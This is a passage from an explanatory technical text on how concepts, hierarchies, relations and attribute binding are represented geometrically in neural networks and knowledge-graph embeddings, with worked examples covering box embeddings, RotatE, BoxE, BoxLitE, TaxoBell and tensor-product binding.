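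The system depends on people to choose the domains in advance and label the images. Shaikh and colleagues developed a version that needs fewer labels per image. With two labels on each of 6,000 images, test accuracy was at least 98% in every domain. With one label on each of 12,000 images, it fell to 95% for size and 92% for position. All three training sets contain 12,000 labels, so these results show that the labels can be spread over more images, but not that the system needs fewer labels in total.

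The axes were also imperfectly separated. The network had two spare axes for variation that the four domains didn't cover, but one of them picked up some information about size, so labeling one axis doesn't keep the same information out of the others.

### Directions in a ready-made embedding

A model trained on huge amounts of text assigns a vector, called an embedding, to a word or phrase, and these embeddings may contain a usable direction for sweetness. To look for it, a researcher can average the embeddings of a few sweet foods and subtract the average for a few foods that are not sweet. Any other food's score is the dot product of its embedding with this direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers used similar differences in older word embeddings to study class,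 gender and status.

This method takes little effort, but the examples determine what the direction measures. In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) warn that if banana is the only example of a sweet food, the direction might capture yellowness. They propose embedding a description of a typical case instead. The sweetness direction is then the embedding of "a very sweet food", and a food's sweetness is the dot product of its embedding and that one.

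This barely works in the unmodified language model Llama3-8B, because general descriptions and the names of particular foods occupy different parts of the space. Kumar and colleagues brought them together by training the model further (fine-tuning). They used GPT-4o to generate 123 properties, such as "long river", each with seven examples, such as the Nile. Each property also had three related but wrong alternatives, such as "short river", and one absurd one, such as "small city". Training moved each description closer to the average of its examples than the wrong alternatives were. The full method also trained the model to rank items by human ratings from other perceptual domains. For the taste test, these were rocks, odours and music, so the model never trained on the taste ratings.

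Accuracy is the percentage of food pairs that the method orders the same way as human ratings, with 340 pairs for each of six taste dimensions. Guessing would score 50%. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 53.5% to about 72.6%, with results ranging from 61% for bitterness to 79% for saltiness. The 123 properties alone gave 72.4%, so the ranking data added almost nothing. Kumar and colleagues chose between versions of the method by their accuracy on taste, so the taste result may be slightly inflated.

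Rotating the descriptions onto the items without changing the model gave only 54.6%. Fine-tuning therefore changed the space itself, so the fine-tuned model's sweetness axis doesn't show how the original model represents sweetness.

The results vary widely between domains and between dimensions of the same domain. The table gives the correlation between the method's scores and human ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relationship.

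| Domain | Best dimension | Worst dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taste | Sweetness, 0.75 | Bitterness, 0.28 |
| Rocks | Lightness, 0.71 | Roughness, 0.01 |
| Odour | Pleasantness, 0.49 | Familiarity, 0.01 |
| Emotions that music evokes | Tenderness, 0.51 | Wonder, 0.23 |

The correlation for grain size in rocks was 0.23, against 0.86 for the map that Sanders and colleagues built from GPT-4o's judgements. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4o was given photographs and Sanders and colleagues fitted their map to human data, while Kumar and colleagues used only words. Outside perception, the method ordered 78% of pairs correctly for the height of objects, 71% for film descriptions such as "scary", and 58% for mass. It averaged 68.4% over seven such datasets. Asking GPT-4.1 directly which of two items ranked higher gave 81.3%, though it did slightly worse than the embedding method on taste.

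At 72.6% accuracy, more than one comparison in four is wrong. A ranking of ten foods along one of these axes would, on average, have about 12 of its 45 pairs in the wrong order. The sweetness scores separate clearly sweet foods from clearly unsweet ones fairly well, but are less reliable for the foods in between.

The errors also follow a pattern. Coffee with sugar scored much too high for sweetness, radish with salt too high for saltiness, and broccoli with cream too high for fattiness. The axis labelled "sweetness" seems to measure partly how sweet a food is and partly whether its name mentions something sweet. In a separate test on recipes, the method matched "a dessert made with brown rice" to a dish of brown rice and mushrooms, and it handled requests such as "lactose-free" poorly. Readers who know about these errors can allow for them, but they can't detect them from the label alone.

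A score on a named dimension also doesn't show that a model uses that dimension unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* tested this on 93 words. Language models reached 78.4% of the agreement that people have with one another when asked to rate the words on named dimensions, but only 31.8% when they listed each concept's properties freely.

### Naming axes after training

*A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CATS Net, a network that learns its own concept space. It represents each of 1,000 image categories as 20 numbers, one for each axis of the space. One module converts the 20 numbers for "apple" into multipliers that strengthen or weaken the image features in a second module, which then classifies a picture as an apple or not. Training alternates between adjusting the modules and adjusting the 20 numbers,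 and nobody assigns meanings to the axes.

Accuracy on new images ranged from 86% to 100% across categories, compared with 50% for guessing. Learning the concept vectors helped most when the modules were small. With one layer in each module, accuracy was 79% with fixed random vectors and 95% with learned ones.

Guo and colleagues trained 30 of these networks and compared the distances between 332 concepts with the distances in two models of human concepts. The average of the 30 spaces correlated at 0.29 with a model built from people's similarity judgements, and at 0.14 with one built from dimensions chosen on neurobiological grounds. For individual networks, the mean correlations were below 0.1. The resemblance is slight, though unlikely to be due to chance.

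The concept space also matched patterns of activity in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The module that produces the multipliers matched a brain network that controls the use of knowledge about meaning. A match in the overall arrangement of concepts can't show what any one of the 20 axes means.

Vectors could be translated between separately trained CATS Nets, as they could between the networks in Maiorca's work. In one experiment, a "student" network learned 99 categories and a "teacher" learned those and one more. Guo and colleagues trained a translator between the two spaces and used it to convert the teacher's vector for the extra category. With the converted vector, the student recognised that category with 73% accuracy on average, without any change to its own modules.

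To name the axes, Guo and colleagues took 49 dimensions, such as "food" and "furniture", from the model based on similarity judgements, and searched each network for the axis that correlated best with each dimension. For "food", "furniture", "metal/tool" and "long/thin", the best correlation was statistically significant at the usual threshold in almost all 30 networks. Picking the best of 20 axes makes a significant result more likely. If the axes were unrelated to the dimension and to one another, at least one would reach significance by chance in about 64% of networks. The four dimensions had significant matches in more networks than that, so the networks probably do represent something related to them. But with 334 concepts, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to be significant, and an axis that correlated that weakly with "food" would not reliably separate foods from other concepts.

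## How can geometry express hierarchy and relations?

The spaces described so far mostly record what one thing is like, such as how sweet a banana is. But much of what people know connects two things, such as that a dog is a kind of animal or that Paris is the capital of France. Computer scientists store such facts in knowledge graphs, which are collections of triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). These graphs have large gaps. Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020) note in *BoxE* that 71% of the people in Freebase, a well-known graph, have no link to a place of birth. Researchers turn knowledge graphs into geometry mainly to fill such gaps. They give every item a place in a space and look for missing facts that fit the arrangement.

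Geometric representations express hierarchy and relations in two main ways. They place one region inside another to show that one concept is a kind of another, and they express other relations as a movement from the first item to the second. The builder decides what containment and movement mean, but the model learns the positions during training, and the individual axes usually have no names.

### Boxes inside boxes

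A box embedding represents a concept as a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, or as the equivalent shape in more dimensions. Here are three boxes in a square whose sides have length 1:

| Concept | Horizontal range | Vertical range | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Dog | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Pet | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.20 |

Both of dog's ranges fall within animal's, so the dog box lies inside the animal box. This expresses the rule that every dog is an animal. Boxes that overlap only partly can express probabilities, using a formula that Mishra, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBell*, take from earlier work:

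P(B given A) = area of the overlap of A and B / area of A

The dog box lies entirely inside the animal box, so P(animal given dog) is 0.06/0.06 = 1, while P(dog given animal) is 0.06/0.40 = 0.15. A distance can't express this difference because it is the same in both directions. Dog and pet overlap between 0.2 and 0.3 horizontally and between 0.2 and 0.4 vertically, an area of 0.02, so P(pet given dog) is 0.02/0.06, or one third. Part of the pet box extends above the animal box, so P(animal given pet) is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. If the builder wanted every pet to be an animal, training would have to move or shrink the pet box.

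### Corners, cones and room for trees

Order embeddings use a simpler kind of containment, in which each concept is a point and its region is everything above and to the right of that point. If animal is at (1, 2) and dog is at (3, 4), the embedding represents dog as a kind of animal because both of dog's coordinates are at least as large. But any two of these regions overlap. If cat is at (5, 2), the point (5, 4) lies in both the dog region and the cat region, so the space can't express that no dog is a cat. Boxes can express this because they also have upper edges, which allow two boxes to be completely separate.

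Cones are regions that widen outwards from a point, and some versions can also express "not". *Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which "dog" could be the upper-right quarter of a plane and "not dog" the lower-left quarter. An item in either of the other quarters counts as neither, so the space can represent that it is unknown whether the item is a dog.

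Large hierarchies also need a lot of room. If every item in a tree has two children, the number of items doubles at each level and reaches 1,024 at level 10. Suppose we draw the tree outwards from a centre on a flat sheet, with each level one unit further out. The circle for level 10 has a circumference of 2π × 10, or about 63 units, which leaves about 0.06 units per item. At level 20, which has over a million items, each item has about 0.0001 units.

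Hyperbolic space is a curved space in which the circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius r. In the standard hyperbolic plane it is 2π sinh(r), which is close to π·eʳ for large r. If the number of items in a tree doubles at each level, and level n is placed at radius n, the circle for level 10 has a circumference of about 69,000 units, or 68 per item. At level 20 there are about 1,450 units per item. Distances also behave much as they do in a tree, because the shortest path between two items far out on different branches bends back towards the centre, like a route through their common ancestor.

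Kronström, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs*, describe a related method, HAKE, that uses ordinary space. It uses polar coordinates to separate an item's depth in the hierarchy from its similarity to other items at that depth. Both approaches represent an item as a point whose position shows how general it is. A builder who wants to represent containment explicitly still has to add regions such as cones.

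### Relations as movements

In a model called TransE, each relation is an arrow that leads from the first item to the second. If Paris is at (1, 2) and France is at (4, 3), then "capital of" is the arrow (3, 1), and adding it to Berlin's position should lead to Germany. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, write the model's score for a fact with first item h, relation r and second item t as

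score = −‖h + r − t‖

The score is highest, at zero, when the arrow lands exactly on t. Unlike a list of features, this representation depends on the order of the items. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" get different scores unless the arrow for "loves" has length zero or is perpendicular to the line between them.

TransE fails for symmetric relations such as marriage. If Ann (a) is married to Bob (b), then a + r = b, where r is the vector for "married to". Bob is also married to Ann, so b + r = a. Adding the two equations gives 2r = 0, so r = 0 and a = b, which puts both spouses at the same point. Relations with several answers cause a similar problem. If "has child" leads from Ann to both of her children, the children must be at the same point. A trained model can avoid this by satisfying the equations only approximately, but it then gives some true facts worse scores.

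Sun and colleagues' RotatE replaces the arrow with a rotation. Each item is a list of points, each on its own plane, and a relation turns each point around the centre of its plane by a fixed angle. Marriage can be a half turn, because it holds in both directions and two half turns lead back to the start. Ann could be at 30 degrees and Bob at 210, so they no longer have to share a point. To reverse a relation, the model turns the other way, and to follow one relation with another, it adds their angles.

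Angles add up to the same total in any order, so RotatE can't distinguish the order in which relations are applied. Suppose "mother" is a turn of 40 degrees from a person to their mother, and "brother" is a turn of 70 degrees from a person to their brother. Ann's mother's brother is then 40 + 70 = 110 degrees from Ann, and her brother's mother is 70 + 40 = 110 degrees from her, so RotatE puts Ann's uncle and her mother at the same point. TransE has the same limitation, because adding arrows in a different order also gives the same result. The order of rotations in three dimensions does matter, so a model built on them could separate Ann's uncle from her mother.

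Abboud and colleagues give another example, in which a cousin's child is a relative. "Cousin" and "relative" are both symmetric, so RotatE must represent each as no turn or a half turn. The turn for "child" is the difference between them, so it must also be no turn or a half turn, which makes "child" symmetric. If Bob is Ann's child, RotatE would also predict that Ann is Bob's child.

### Boxes for relations

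Abboud and colleagues' BoxE model uses containment to represent relations. Each relation has two boxes, one for the first item in a fact and one for the second. Each item has a position and a second vector, its bump, which shifts whatever it is paired with. "Ann is married to Bob" holds if Ann's position plus Bob's bump is in the first box and Bob's position plus Ann's bump is in the second. Without bumps, the model would mix up facts. For example, if Ann is married to Bob and Cara is married to Dan, Ann and Cara would both have to be in the first box and Bob and Dan in the second, so Ann would also count as married to Dan.

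BoxE represents rules about relations as arrangements of boxes. "Mother of" implies "parent of" if each of its boxes lies inside the corresponding box for "parent of". A relation is symmetric if its two boxes are identical. Abboud and colleagues argue that BoxE is easier to interpret because people can read such rules directly from the boxes.

The table gives their results for four models. The fourth, ComplEx, represents the two items and the relation as vectors of complex numbers, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. "One rule" means the model can express a single rule of that type but not every combination of several. For example, TransE can express either that a mother's son is a sibling or that a mother's daughter is a sibling, but it can't express both without making "son" and "daughter" the same arrow.

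| Pattern | Example | TransE | RotatE | ComplEx | BoxE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetry | If Ann is married to Bob, Bob is married to Ann | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Antisymmetry | If Ann is Bob's mother, Bob is not Ann's mother | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inversion | "Parent of" is the reverse of "child of" | One rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Composition | A mother's husband is a father | One rule | One rule | No | No |
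| Hierarchy | "Mother of" implies "parent of" | No | No | One rule | Yes |
| Intersection | A sibling born on the same day is a twin | One rule | One rule | No | Yes |
| Mutual exclusion | Nobody both likes and dislikes the same person | Yes | Yes | One rule | Yes |

A model that can express more patterns doesn't always predict missing facts better. The usual measure is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank over the correct answers, so a model that always ranks the right answer first scores 1. On YAGO3-10, a large general knowledge graph, BoxE scored 0.567 and RotatE 0.495. On WN18RR, a graph of word relations, RotatE scored higher, 0.476 to BoxE's 0.451. Abboud and colleagues attribute RotatE's lead partly to a flaw in the model. In RotatE, following one symmetric relation with another always gives a symmetric relation, which is wrong in general but helps on WN18RR, where four of the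 eleven relations are symmetric.

Abboud and colleagues also prove that BoxE can fit any set of true and false facts if it has as many dimensions as the number of items times the number of relations. For a widely used subset of Freebase, with 14,541 items and 237 relations, that is about 3.4 million dimensions. Their main comparison used at most 1,000. Real graphs may need far fewer dimensions than the proof requires, but the proof doesn't show that models of the size people train can fit them.

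### Does the geometry keep to the facts and rules?

The table covers rules on their own. Bourgaux and colleagues show that BoxE can fail when a rule has to hold alongside particular facts. Suppose that Ann likes Bob and dislikes Cara, while Dan likes Cara and dislikes Bob. These facts are consistent with the rule that nobody both likes and dislikes the same person. To express the rule, BoxE must keep the boxes for "likes" and "dislikes" apart along some axis. Say it separates the boxes for the first person, with "likes" lower down:

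- From Ann's feelings, Ann's position plus Bob's bump is lower than Ann's position plus Cara's bump, so Bob's bump is smaller than Cara's.
- From Dan's feelings, Dan's position plus Cara's bump is lower than Dan's position plus Bob's bump, so Cara's bump is smaller than Bob's.

The two can't both be true, and the same contradiction arises if "likes" is higher up or if the model separates the boxes for the second person instead. Adding dimensions doesn't remove the contradiction.

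Convexity, which Gärdenfors expects of natural properties, creates a similar limit for relations. Bourgaux and colleagues repeat a proof by Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert that applies when each relation is a convex region in a space of pairs. Suppose Ann and Bob trust each other but distrust themselves. If Ann is at 0 and Bob is at 1, the trusting pairs are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the distrusting pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each set of pairs forms opposite corners of a square, and a convex region that contains two corners also contains the diagonal between them. The two diagonals cross at (½, ½), so the regions for "trust" and "distrust" overlap there, even though nobody in the example feels both towards the same person.

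An embedding is faithful if it keeps to the stated facts and rules, and researchers use stricter and looser versions of this idea. Take a small knowledge base which states that every dog is an animal, that no dog is a cat, and that Rex is a dog:

- **Entailment:** Everything that follows from the knowledge base holds in the geometry. Rex's point must therefore be in the animal box.
- **Weak faithfulness:** Everything that holds in the geometry is consistent with the knowledge base. Rex may be in the pet box, but not in the cat box.
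- **Strong faithfulness:** Everything that holds in the geometry follows from the knowledge base. Rex can't be in the pet box, because nothing states or implies that Rex is a pet.

An embedding with both entailment and strong faithfulness matches the knowledge base exactly, so it can't be used to predict new facts. Most people build these systems to make such predictions, so weak faithfulness is often the more useful goal.

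Bourgaux and colleagues also separate the claim that a faithful embedding exists from the claim that every embedding that satisfies the knowledge base is faithful. They find that many methods, especially those with working software, lack properties that researchers have claimed for them or can't have them all at once. For example, ELEm, which represents concepts as balls, can fit a contradiction perfectly. If a knowledge base states that there are no unicorns and that Rex is a unicorn, ELEm can shrink both Rex and the unicorn concept to empty balls, and one empty ball counts as inside the other.

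Like BoxE, Box²EL uses bumps, but its training error reaches zero only when every bump is zero. It then mixes up facts that bumps are meant to keep separate. If every dog has a paw as a part and every car has a wheel as a part, a perfectly trained Box²EL model also implies that every dog has a wheel as a part.

### What BoxLitE guarantees

Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues (2026) designed BoxLitE around such guarantees. It covers DL-Liteᴴ, a language for rules such as "every mother is a parent", "everyone who has a child is a parent", "'mother of' implies 'parent of'" and "no father is a mother". They prove that every consistent knowledge base in this language has a BoxLitE embedding that is weakly faithful and makes everything that follows from the knowledge base true. The embedding they construct in the proof is also strongly faithful.

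BoxLitE treats the rules as hard constraints when finding embeddings, so every solution it accepts satisfies all of them. Most methods only penalise broken rules during training, which can leave some broken. BoxLitE uses convex optimization, in which any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall.

This approach rules out conditions joined by "and", such as "anyone who is a woman and a parent is a mother". In a convex problem, the average of two valid arrangements must also be valid. Suppose the mother box ends at 0 on some axis. The rule holds there if the woman box ends at 1 and the parent box at 0, because their overlap ends at 0. It also holds if the two endpoints are swapped. But in the average of these arrangements, both boxes end at ½, so their overlap extends beyond the mother box and breaks the rule.

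The guarantee for individual facts may also need a very large space. For the rules alone, a sufficient number of dimensions is the number of concepts plus three times the number of relations. With 10 concepts and 5 relations, that is 25. For the facts as well, the formula is

concepts + relations × (2 + individuals + 2 × relations)

With 1,000 individuals, this gives 10 + 5 × (2 + 1,000 + 10) = 5,070 dimensions. Lourenço and colleagues suspect that the estimate for the rules alone is higher than necessary.

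The tests of BoxLitE used four datasets of family relationships with 300 to 3,014 training facts. They covered 354 choices of settings per dataset, and finding a solution took 12 to 26 seconds for each choice. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks for facts that follow from the training facts and rules.

| Training facts | BoxLitE | BoxE | RotatE | ComplEx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0.720 | 0.826 | 0.474 | 0.322 |
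| 500 | 0.549 | 0.432 | 0.209 | 0.341 |
| 1,001 | 0.433 | 0.894 | 0.177 | 0.184 |
| 3,014 | 0.444 | 0.626 | 0.245 | 0.134 |

BoxE performed best on three of the four sets, even though only BoxLitE received the rules. Lourenço and colleagues suggest that BoxE benefited from a better search for settings, which may explain some of the gap.

BoxLitE's accuracy also seems to be in some tension with its guarantee. Its rules hold under any settings, but the theorem about individual facts assumes that the builder turns off a penalty that pushes individuals out of boxes they haven't been assigned to. Without that penalty, the score fell from 0.720 to 0.632 on the smallest set and from 0.444 to 0.339 on the largest. Lourenço and colleagues report, however, that their software found faithful solutions in practice.

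### Boxes at work in taxonomies and yeast

Mishra and colleagues use boxes to add new concepts to an existing taxonomy, such as placing "oil spill" under "chemical waste". Ordinary boxes are hard to train for this. When two boxes don't touch, moving one slightly usually leaves their overlap at zero, so the overlap can't be used to work out which way to move it. Their method, TaxoBell, converts each box into a bell curve whose mean is the box's centre and whose standard deviation is half the box's width. Bell curves always overlap a little, so the overlap can always be used to work out which changes would help.

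TaxoBell tells parent from child using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one curve approximates another. If a child and parent have the same centre but standard deviations of 1 and 3, the divergence is 0.65 when the parent approximates the child and 2.90 when the child approximates the parent. The second value is larger because the narrow curve misses much of the wide one, while the wide curve covers the narrow one reasonably well.

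Mishra and colleagues removed 20% of the lowest-level concepts from each of five taxonomies and asked the system to put them back. The table shows how often the first choice was correct on three of those taxonomies. TaxoBell's results are given as a range because it has two ways of ranking candidates.

| Taxonomy | TaxoBell | Best earlier method tested | Earlier box method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
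| Science | 48–49% | 39.5% | 25.3% |
| Environment | 47% | 42.1% | 32.3% |
| WordNet | 36–37% | 27.2% | 22.3% |

TaxoBell's first choice was still wrong more than half the time. On MeSH, a medical taxonomy with 9,710 concepts, it was right for about 26% of new concepts. Some mistakes were close to correct, such as putting "orthopedics" under "rheumatology" instead of "medical science". Others made less sense, such as putting "infanticide" under "low-birth-weight baby".

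When Mishra and colleagues derived bell curves directly from a language model's vectors, without using boxes, accuracy on the science taxonomy fell from 52% to 6% with one of the ranking methods. But this version also removed the parts of the network that learn each concept's centre and width, so the drop doesn't show how much the box shape contributes.

Kronström and colleagues tested whether hierarchies help predict experimental results. They built a knowledge graph of yeast biology and trained a graph neural network, in which each item collects information from its neighbours, to predict how well yeast grows without a given pair of genes. The data covered about 10 million pairs. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

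| Model | R² |
| --- | --- |
| No hierarchy | 0.348 |
| Hierarchy as extra links in the graph | 0.350 |
| Boxes trained in advance as the starting point | 0.360 |
| The same, plus a penalty for too little overlap | 0.368 |
| The same, plus a penalty for the distance by which a box sticks out | 0.377 |

The best model was significantly better than the three without a penalty, but it scored only about 0.03 higher than using no hierarchy. On 15,095 triple deletions, the distance penalty raised R² from 0.380 to 0.415. These scores are higher than those for pairs partly because the model was trained on the individual genes, which it wasn't in the main test.

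In the same study, the model's most important pairs of traits suggested a link between how yeast uses inositol, a nutrient, and how well it resists salt. An experiment confirmed that inositol protects yeast from salt stress. But the procedure that found this link doesn't depend on the boxes, so the result isn't evidence for using them.

### What a person can check

Checking containment is simple, even when no axis has a name. One box is inside another if, on every axis, its lower edge is no lower than the other's and its upper edge is no higher. This takes 100 comparisons in 50 dimensions. A computer can use this test to check every rule in a large hierarchy.

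Seeing the arrangement is much harder. Suppose that 5% of the dog box's width sticks out of the animal box on each of 50 axes. In a drawing of any two axes, about 90% of the dog box would be inside the animal box, and the rule would look nearly right. But across all 50 axes, only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of the dog box would be inside, so P(animal given dog) would be about 0.08.

Boxes trained in only two dimensions can be drawn directly, but they can be less accurate. Kronström and colleagues trained such boxes for part of their yeast hierarchy and found clear violations of the hierarchy after the network had processed them. The distance penalty gave the best growth predictions but produced almost identical boxes for concepts with the same parent. The overlap penalty gave slightly worse predictions but seemed to represent the hierarchy better. TaxoBell's drawings also depend on how much of each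 bell curve someone chooses to include in the box. In one example from MeSH, boxes extending one standard deviation from the centre showed the correct parents, while boxes extending two suggested a false link between "orthopedic equipment" and "artificial limb".

Even a rule that holds exactly between boxes may not determine the system's answers. Bourgaux and colleagues point out that these systems often score facts, and that it is hard to set a threshold for counting a fact as true, so people mostly use the scores to rank candidates. To predict the system's answers, someone would need to check the ranking as well as the boxes.

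## How can one vector hold several objects with their attributes?

Box and arrow models give every item a place of its own. But a network often has to describe a whole scene or sentence in a single activation, and that activation must record which attribute belongs to which object. Suppose a picture shows a red circle and a blue square, and a system has one vector for each of the four concepts. It could describe the picture by adding them:

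red + circle + blue + square

A picture of a blue circle and a red square gives the same sum, because the order of addition makes no difference. The sum shows which concepts are present but not which ones belong together. Researchers call this the binding problem.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cites studies in which CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, often failed to connect attributes with the right objects. It adds that those studies relied mainly on linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a feature from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. AI agents that operate software make a related mistake. In tests reported in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026), agents never chose the wrong tool but sometimes used the right one on the wrong target, for example by emailing the wrong Alex.

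A system could avoid the problem by using a separate vector for every combination, such as "red circle". But 100 colours and 100 shapes would need 10,000 vectors, and nothing would connect "red circle" with "red square". Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same complaint about features such as "John-as-lover".

### Multiplying instead of adding

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed using multiplication to bind attributes to objects. Each colour is a filler, and each shape defines a role, such as "the colour of the circle". The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role and arranges the results in a grid. The system then adds the grids for all the pairs.

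Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), circle (1, 0) and square (0, 1). In each grid below, the left column belongs to the circle and the right column to the square.

| | Red circle, blue square | Blue circle, red square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red row | 1 0 | 0 1 |
| Blue row | 0 1 | 1 0 |

The first grid is the identity matrix and the second is its mirror image, so the two scenes now have different representations. We can find the colour of the circle by unbinding, which means multiplying each row by the circle's vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results within each row. The first grid gives (1, 0), which is red, and the second gives (0, 1), which is blue.

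These grids are easy to read because each number stands for one combination. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that a network could use tensor products even if you can't see them in its raw numbers. Turning or stretching the axes hides the pattern, as it did with the taste scores, but keeps the structure.

### When roles overlap

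Unbinding worked perfectly because the vectors for circle and square are at right angles. Suppose the square's vector is (0.6, 0.8) instead, which points partly in the same direction as the circle's. A query returns each filler multiplied by the dot product of its role with the query, so asking for the colour of the circle gives

red × 1 + blue × 0.6 = (1, 0.6)

The query returns red plus 0.6 times the wrong filler. We can remove this error by querying with a dual vector, which has a dot product of 1 with the circle's vector and 0 with the square's. The circle's dual vector is (1, −0.75), because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and querying with it returns exactly red. The square's dual vector is (0, 1.25).

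Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that dual vectors exist whenever no role vector is a combination of the others, which requires at least as many dimensions as roles. But dual vectors become sensitive to errors when the role vectors overlap heavily. If the square were at (0.96, 0.28), the dual vector for the circle would be about (1, −3.43), and it could magnify an error in the grid by up to 3.6 times. Reading the grid also requires knowing every role vector, because someone who knew only the vector for "circle" could not remove the blue.

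### Keeping the size fixed

Binding two vectors of 1,000 entries produces a grid of a million numbers, and binding that grid to another role vector of the same length produces a billion. Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by binding two vectors into a third of the same length. Du, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-Layer Design of Vector-Symbolic Computing* that these systems usually start from random vectors of at least 1,000 entries, because long random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles to one another.

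In one version, every entry is 1 or −1, and binding multiplies entries in the same position. If red begins (1, −1, 1, 1) and circle begins (−1, −1, 1, −1), "red circle" begins (−1, 1, 1, −1). Multiplying "red circle" by circle restores red, because each entry of circle times itself is 1.

Another version uses circular convolution, which compresses the tensor product's grid by adding up its entries along diagonals that wrap around the edges. In the small example with right-angled roles, the first scene becomes (2, 0) and the second (0, 2), so they remain distinct. But "red circle" and "blue square" each become (1, 0), so the first scene has the same vector as a picture of two red circles. Such collisions are very unlikely with long random vectors.

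Compression still adds noise. Suppose a system binds 10 fillers to 10 roles, using vectors of 10,000 entries that are each 1 or −1, and adds up the results. Unbinding one role returns its filler plus nine meaningless products. The dot product of this result with the correct filler has two parts:

- **Signal:** The correct filler matches itself in all 10,000 entries, which contributes 10,000.
- **Noise:** Each of the other nine products contributes a sum of 10,000 random values of 1 or −1, typically about √10,000 = 100 in size. Nine independent sums together give about √9 × 100 = 300.

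An incorrect filler scores around zero, give or take about 316. The system therefore compares the noisy result with a stored list of known vectors and picks the best match, a step called clean-up memory. With 10 pairs, the correct filler scores highest almost every time. With 1,000 pairs, the correct filler still scores 10,000 on average, but the noise rises to about 3,160, and the best of 3,000 incorrect candidates would typically score about 11,000. Clean-up works only for concepts on the list, and it always finds a closest match, so a system needs a minimum score to recognise when none of the known concepts is present.

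Multiplying vectors doesn't record their order, so representing a sequence requires another operation. If we spelled "good" by multiplying its letters' vectors, the two o's would cancel and leave the same vector as "gd". Du and colleagues describe the usual solution, which shifts the entries of each letter's vector by a different amount for each position in the word.

### Binding objects to positions

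A stored list of random vectors can cover colours and shapes, but not every position, because a position can be any number, such as 2.37. Spatial semantic pointers, which Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo developed, represent positions by binding a vector to itself. With suitably chosen vectors, binding by circular convolution works like rotation in the RotatE model. Each vector corresponds to a list of angles, and binding adds the angles. If X represents one step to the right, binding three copies of X triples its angles and represents three steps. Multiplying the angles by 2.37 gives the vector for 2.37 steps.

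With a second vector, Y, for steps upwards, the vector for any point is

P(x, y) = Xˣ ⊛ Yʸ

where ⊛ is circular convolution. A scene could then be

red circle ⊛ P(2, 3) + blue square ⊛ P(5, 1)

Unbinding "red circle" from the scene gives a noisy version of P(2, 3). A system can identify the position by comparing this result with the vectors for many positions. Unbinding P(5, 1) shows what is at that point. Binding the whole scene to P(1, 0) moves every object one step to the right.

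These vectors also preserve distance. If the angles of X are spread evenly around the circle, the similarity of two positions d steps apart horizontally is about sin(πd)/(πd). This is 1 at the same position, 0.64 half a step away and 0 a full step away. Du and colleagues describe a wider family of encodings in which the dot product approximates how close two values are. Such encodings partly resolve the tension between binding and similarity that Piantadosi and colleagues noted. But a query about one object's position would also return 0.64 of any object half a step away, so nearby objects interfere as overlapping roles do.

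### Do trained networks bind this way?

Smolensky designed tensor products as an encoding, and Zhang and McCoy tested whether ordinary networks learn a similar one. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. Each network compresses the sequence into one vector, and a second part of the network writes the answer from that vector. Zhang and McCoy fitted a tensor product formula to this vector, with symbols as fillers and positions as roles, and allowed the result to be rotated and stretched. When they replaced the network's own vector with the formula's output, the network still wrote the whole answer correctly 99.97% of the time.

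They also applied the formula to 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", in which only the subject, verb and object varied. R², where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.90 to 0.94 for three embedding models and 0.64 to 0.74 for three language models, using the language models' activations at the full stop. The formula adds up one contribution from each of the three varying words, so the unexplained 26% to 36% of the variance in the language models must come from imperfect fitting or interactions between the words.

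Zhang and McCoy also tested whether a word such as "linguist" contributes in a related way as subject and as object. A good fit alone doesn't show this, because the formula had enough dimensions to give every combination of word and role its own unrelated vector. They therefore fitted the formula without certain combinations, such as "professor" as subject, and applied it to sentences that contained them. The average R² for the embedding models was 0.95, compared with 0.97 for combinations included in the fitting. For the symbol sequences, the networks wrote 94% of answers correctly when given the formula's output, and 82% in the worst case. The networks' own training had included the omitted combinations, so the test shows that their encodings follow a shared pattern, but not that they can handle combinations they weren't trained on.

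### What probes, analogies and dictionaries have in common

Several familiar findings follow from this structure:

- **Analogies:** The sequences 2 1 7 and 2 5 7 differ only in their second symbol. When we subtract one tensor product from the other, everything cancels except (5 − 1) ⊗ second. The same difference separates 3 1 0 from 3 5 0, so adding it to one sequence changes the second symbol, much as adding "cars" minus "car" makes a noun plural.
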